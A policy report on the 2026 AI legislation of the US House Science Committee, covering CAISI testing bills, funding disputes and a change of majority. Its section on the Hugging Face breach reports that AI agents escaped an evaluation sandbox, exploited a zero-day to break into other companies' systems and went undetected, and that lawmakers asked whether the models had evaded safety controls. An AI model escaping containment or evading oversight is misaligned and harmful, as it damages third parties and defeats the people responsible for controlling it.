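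The draft met the demand for federal rules alongside preemption, but objections continued. Brad Carson of ARI said it would turn a floor under AI regulation into a ceiling, preventing states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Cybersecurity Dive reported that some Republicans also feared the rules would hold back innovation.

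The three co-chairs of the Democratic commission rejected the draft the day it appeared. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, said it could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Lofgren did not sign their statement, and neither she nor Babin is known to have taken a public position on the draft that month. Two members of their committee, Subramanyam and Florida Republican Scott Franklin, supported its release, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

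Two weeks later, on 18 June, Obernolte introduced a separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, with Foushee, Babin and two other Republicans as original sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill would not preempt state laws, so the Science Committee could take up the centre, which both parties supported, without first settling what to do about those laws.

### The centre for AI testing in H.R. 9363

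The committee marked up H.R. 9363 and nine other AI bills on 25 June, more than five months after Babin promised bills within weeks. It approved all ten, which addressed much of Lofgren's complaint from December.

H.R. 9363 passed 29–0. It would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though one line near the end of the substitute text still called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would make voluntary agreements with companies to test their AI systems for national and economic security risks, including whether the systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the tests could be classified. The centre would also study ways of attacking AI systems, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries.

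The bill gives the centre 180 days to define which systems it covers, in coordination with other agencies. The definition would have to identify systems with national or economic security implications. That would steer the centre toward the most capable models, although Kratsios thinks testers already focus on them too much.

House Science Committee Republicans' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the committee's starting text, keeps the 2024 bill's limits on regulation. It also bars the centre from publishing a company's information without consent. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a much stronger role, with licensed auditors and mandatory incident reports.

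Members widened the centre's work through three Democratic amendments, all adopted by voice vote:

- Foster's amendment was meant to ensure that the centre develops standards for AI agents.
- Foushee's added research on explainability and interpretability, which concern why a model gives a particular answer and what happens inside it. The text already mentioned interpretability, but only as a subject for standards.
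- Whitesides's told the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, or AI systems doing the work of AI researchers.

The Whitesides amendment went furthest beyond the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick had cited when he renamed the institute. It would not restrict such research, so it was compatible with Kratsios's answer in January, but it would give the government an official source of evidence on a risk he had treated as hypothetical. Foushee withdrew another amendment, which would have added assessments of AI's safety for children.

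### How much money CAISI would get

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" for the work the bill assigns and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. His draft with Trahan also included $100 million a year, but for only three years.

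If appropriators kept giving CAISI $10 million a year, however, it would receive $60 million over those six years, whichever amount the bill authorized. The last year's authorization is also doubtful, because the substitute text would end the centre five years after the bill became law. If that happened in late 2026, the centre would close in late 2031, around the start of fiscal 2032.

Obernolte withdrew his amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, but that this should be clearer when the bill was ready for a vote of the full House. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire outside the usual civil service pay rules. That limit may matter as much as the budget, because AI companies pay far more than the government.

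In his opening statement, published by House Science Committee Republicans, Babin said he fully supported the proposed increases and that CAISI's funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments given its importance at this time". But he wanted to authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with its sponsors on the right figure. He did not say who might object to more money, but he was probably thinking of Republicans in the House leadership or the Senate, because Democrats had been asking for it since 2024.

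In September 2024, Lucas had defended a figure of $10 million. Less than two years later, a Republican chairman suggested that $100 million a year might be too little, though he left the lower figure in the bill.

### NAIRR and the other eight bills

The committee also approved H.R. 2385, the CREATE AI Act, 29–0. Under the bill, NAIRR would offer computing power, data and software to researchers, teachers, students and small businesses. Obernolte again argued that advanced research should not happen only inside large companies, which may soon be the only ones able to afford the computing power. Foushee added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another.

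The remaining bills mostly dealt with education, documentation and voluntary standards. House Science Committee Republicans are the source for the votes below, and *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) is the source for the sponsors.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Babin, Lofgren | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI | 29–0 |
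| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Fong, Salinas | Fund AI scholarships, fellowships and training through NSF | 33–0 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Kean, Amo | Support AI lessons and teacher training in schools | 34–1 |
| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | McBride, Obernolte | Test voluntary templates for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Foushee, Moylan | Develop standards for detecting and labelling AI-made content | 35–0 |
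| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Ross, Hurd | Set up a voluntary programme and database for AI flaws | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Lofgren, Lucas | Train people to build, test and govern trustworthy AI | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Subramanyam | Improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use | 34–1 |

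Two Republicans cast the only opposing votes: Mike Kennedy of Utah on the LIFT AI Act and Daniel Webster of Florida on the data centre bill. Neither explained his vote at the markup.

Of these eight, H.R. 9333 has the most to do with safety. It would require NIST to create a reporting programme, whereas the 2024 incident bill would only have required NIST to consider one. House Science Committee Republicans' published highlights say the programme would track failures and security incidents, among other things. Reporting would be voluntary for companies.

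### The amendment Luz Rivas did not offer

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, planned but did not offer an amendment to the data centre bill that would have let NIST study how the centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. At the markup, Roll Call reported, she said the majority had "threatened to pull the bill" if she offered it. As chairman, Babin had the power to do so, but Rivas was not sure whether he or his staff had made the decision.

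Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider or adopt an idea just because someone offered it as an amendment. In Roll Call's account, he did not deny the threat. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* supports part of her story, because it lists her amendment as "withdrawn" and most of the others that members pulled as "offered and withdrawn".

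Rep. Zoe Lofgren welcomed the ten bills in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from her office, but said the process had "strayed from the usual good faith efforts" of the committee. She said Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and barred others from consideration, and mentioned data centres, young people's exposure to AI and community colleges.

Her complaint about community colleges is partly justified. In January Vince Fong, a California Republican, told Kratsios that his NSF education bill would create up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. At the markup Andrea Salinas, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, proposed an amendment allowing up to eight such centres, which suggests that Fong's revised text had dropped them. The amendment failed on a recorded vote, as did one from Foushee to write an existing NSF programme,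 EXPANDAI, into law. But the committee adopted nine other Democratic amendments that day, not counting the sponsors' own rewrites of their bills. One, from Whitesides, provides for workshops and published findings on how AI in the classroom affects children.

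## July to December 2026: AI agent incidents, new inquiries and a change of majority

Kratsios returned to the committee on 22 July 2026, four weeks after the markup, to defend the administration's research priorities for fiscal 2027. He said that overall federal research funding would fall that year but that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. At least part of it would therefore probably be redirected from existing research funding.

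### The July hearing on research priorities

Babin supported the budget more openly than he had the year before, when he promised to review the 2026 request "very thoroughly". In *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*, he said, "A Golden Age is not measured by how much government spends." He wanted to judge the budget by whether it funded the right fields, including AI, quantum technology and nuclear power. He did not mention the amounts the administration requested for NIST or NSF.

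He again cited China to make his case. Private investment in American AI companies had reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, he said, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, yet China's best models trailed America's by only a few points on leading benchmarks. He concluded that this was why the budget mattered, but he did not explain how a smaller research budget would help the United States stay ahead, beyond saying that the government should spend the money well.

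On AI risks, he praised an executive order that he said would protect computer systems from AI-enabled attacks "by partnering with American industry rather than regulating it into the ground". He also described CAISI's testing work as "essential to both national security and American leadership". He had not mentioned CAISI in his July 2025 statement on the AI Action Plan.

Obernolte asked Kratsios whether the centre had enough money. Kratsios said that NIST's AI testing would benefit from more resources and that the government found it hard to recruit AI experts, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. His answer gave some support to the amendments on funding and hiring that Obernolte had withdrawn in June. It was also more favourable to testing than his testimony in January, when he complained that testers paid too much attention to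 frontier models. But he did not commit the administration to a funding figure.

Lofgren's main charge was that the administration was diverting NSF money, which she said would break the funding law Congress had passed in January. She cited reports that it was taking up to 30% of the money from each of the agency's research directorates to create a "slush fund" for its own priorities, according to Kuo (2026) in *Washington Update*. George Whitesides added that NSF had awarded 55% fewer grants than by the same point in 2024, and that its payments were down 30%, to the lowest level in six years.

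When members asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, Kratsios said he was not aware of the details. He had given a similar answer in January about the dismissals at NIST. He said NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. He also defended a proposed rule that, according to Kovac, would let political appointees rather scientific reviewers choose which proposals receive money. Kratsios said that awards would still depend on merit and that the current system produced too few ambitious ideas.

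The dispute affects AI research because NSF funds much of the academic work in the field and the administration wants to put more of the agency's money into AI. A university AI group could gain from the new priorities and still lose a grant that NSF is slow to pay.

Bill Foster raised the risk that had worried him most in January and June. Kuo reported that he said a small, insular group was steering AI and recursive self-improvement. Members also discussed how data centres affect the environment and electricity prices, the subject of the amendment that Luz Rivas had held back in June.

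Neither Babin nor Lofgren would decide the final amounts for NIST and NSF, which get their money from the annual bill for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the whole bill.

### How Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach

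In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw its maker has not yet fixed or may not know about, and also attacked accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI apparently failed to detect and stop them as it happened.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. They wrote that they were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had not noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

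In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how the companies' agents had escaped test environments and hacked other firms. They also called for congressional hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had monitored the agents as closely as it monitored other pre-release testing, and whether the models had ever disabled or evaded its safety controls, according to a copy of the letter from Rep. Casar's office. They also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before the company had better guardrails.

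The most active senator was Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. He called decisions by the company's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

Hawley then held a public hearing on 30 September in the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. He proposed making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might already offer some ways to hold them liable. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI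 Hack*.

Two House Oversight subcommittees held their own hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents on 2 December. Nick Leiserson of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology testified that the country needed leadership from Congress more than at any time in his career (Leiserson, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), Democrats said they planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

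The House Science Committee was less visible. On 15 September Babin released a statement entitled *Chairman Babin Issues Statement Following Briefing on AI Agent Cyber Incident*, which House Science Committee Republicans list among their AI releases. He may have been responding to the Hugging Face breach, since the timing would fit, but the title does not identify the incident or who gave the briefing. The committee does not appear to have held a public hearing on the breach. By its own account, its hearings in the first half of September were about nuclear reactors, disaster-prediction technology and biotechnology.

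Jurisdiction may explain part of the difference. Homeland Security has a subcommittee for cybersecurity and Oversight can investigate almost anything, whereas the Science Committee's main link to the breach is NIST. But the breach happened during a test of AI models, and such testing is CAISI's field, so the committee had a good reason to ask whether the centre could help companies run these tests more safely.

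The committee's June bills would have helped only a little, because they rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily and would not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Obernolte's draft with Trahan did require incident reports.

### The inquiry into foreign influence

On 10 September, the day Hawley's investigation became public, Babin and McCormick announced their own inquiry, which House Science Committee Republicans titled *Babin, McCormick Probe Foreign Influence in U.S. AI and Energy Policy*. The title shows that the two chairmen were investigating AI policy as well as AI companies' technology, and that they connected AI with energy, as the committee had done in its June 2025 hearing on nuclear power for data centres. It does not name any country, organisation or person, or show what evidence the chairmen had.

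### The ten bills after June

At the July hearing Babin listed the ten AI bills among the committee's achievements, alongside bills on quantum research, NASA and weather forecasting. None of the ten appears to have reached a full House vote or passed as part of a larger bill by early December. H.R. 9363 had passed only the committee in July, so GovCIO Media's description of the AI centre that month as "newly authorized" was premature.

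The delay also left the centre's funding unsettled, because in June Obernolte had put off the question until the bill was ready for a House vote.

Any of the ten bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, as all ten of the committee's 2024 AI bills did. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and most would probably find support, since no bill drew more than one opposing vote in June. But the committee would have to hold another markup, under Democratic control. Democrats could add the amendments that Republicans had rejected or kept off the agenda, such as the one on community colleges, though the bills might then lose some Republican votes.

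### Lofgren's plans as chair

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The next morning Lofgren said she would seek to chair the committee. She has led its Democrats since 2023 and has chaired other House panels, but never this one.

Two weeks before the election, Lofgren said that the administration had taken "a sledgehammer" to science and that Democrats would have to put the pieces back together (Daniel, 2026, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*). Her statement on 4 November also put this first, and she promised to continue her investigations and to protect federal research programmes from political interference (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*).

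She mentioned AI later in the statement, alongside fusion and quantum technology. She called for "responsible regulations for AI" that would also encourage innovation, consistent with the middle position she took on state laws in January. She did not say what the regulations should require, and binding rules for AI companies would mostly fall to Energy and Commerce rather than her committee.

She was more specific about money, saying that agencies were withholding funds Congress had told them to spend. The committee would therefore look at language that is "more prescriptive on how money is spent", she said (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026). Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat on the committee, had likewise said over the summer that Congress should give the administration "much less discretion about what to do".

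Tighter instructions would make it harder for an agency to claim that it had a choice. But Lofgren already believes that the administration is breaking spending laws, and if it is, it may ignore tighter instructions too. NIST also lost many of its staff even though Congress largely protected its budget, so a law to protect CAISI might have to set staffing levels as well as spending. Trump could veto such a law.

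On 12 November Lofgren wrote to more than 30 companies, individuals and federal agencies, telling them to preserve their records. The private recipients had ties to investigations the committee's Democrats were already running, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). These recipients included USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, and the climate scientists John Christy and Judith Curry.

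It is unclear whether any AI company received a letter. xAI would have been an obvious recipient, because Lofgren had announced in January that she was investigating sexual images made with Grok. The letters warned private recipients that destroying records "may be interpreted as the deliberate obstruction of Congress's power of inquiry". Lofgren could not yet issue a subpoena, but the letters made it more likely that the records would still exist when she could.

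The committee will have to divide its time between AI and other subjects. Lofgren's other targets include cancelled Energy Department grants, withheld NSF money and the closure of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) research office. *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026), an interview on the January agenda, gave particular attention to the EPA and climate science. When FedScoop asked where the committee might start, Lofgren said that everything was on the table.

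She named AI, quantum and fusion as her legislative priorities and said all three had a history of bipartisan work, but she thought AI might be the trickiest because it had become more politicised. The June votes suggest this is less true of bills on testing, education and voluntary standards, which committee Republicans supported almost unanimously. Her warning applies more to the questions those bills left out, such as whether federal law should override state laws and whether AI companies should face binding safety rules.
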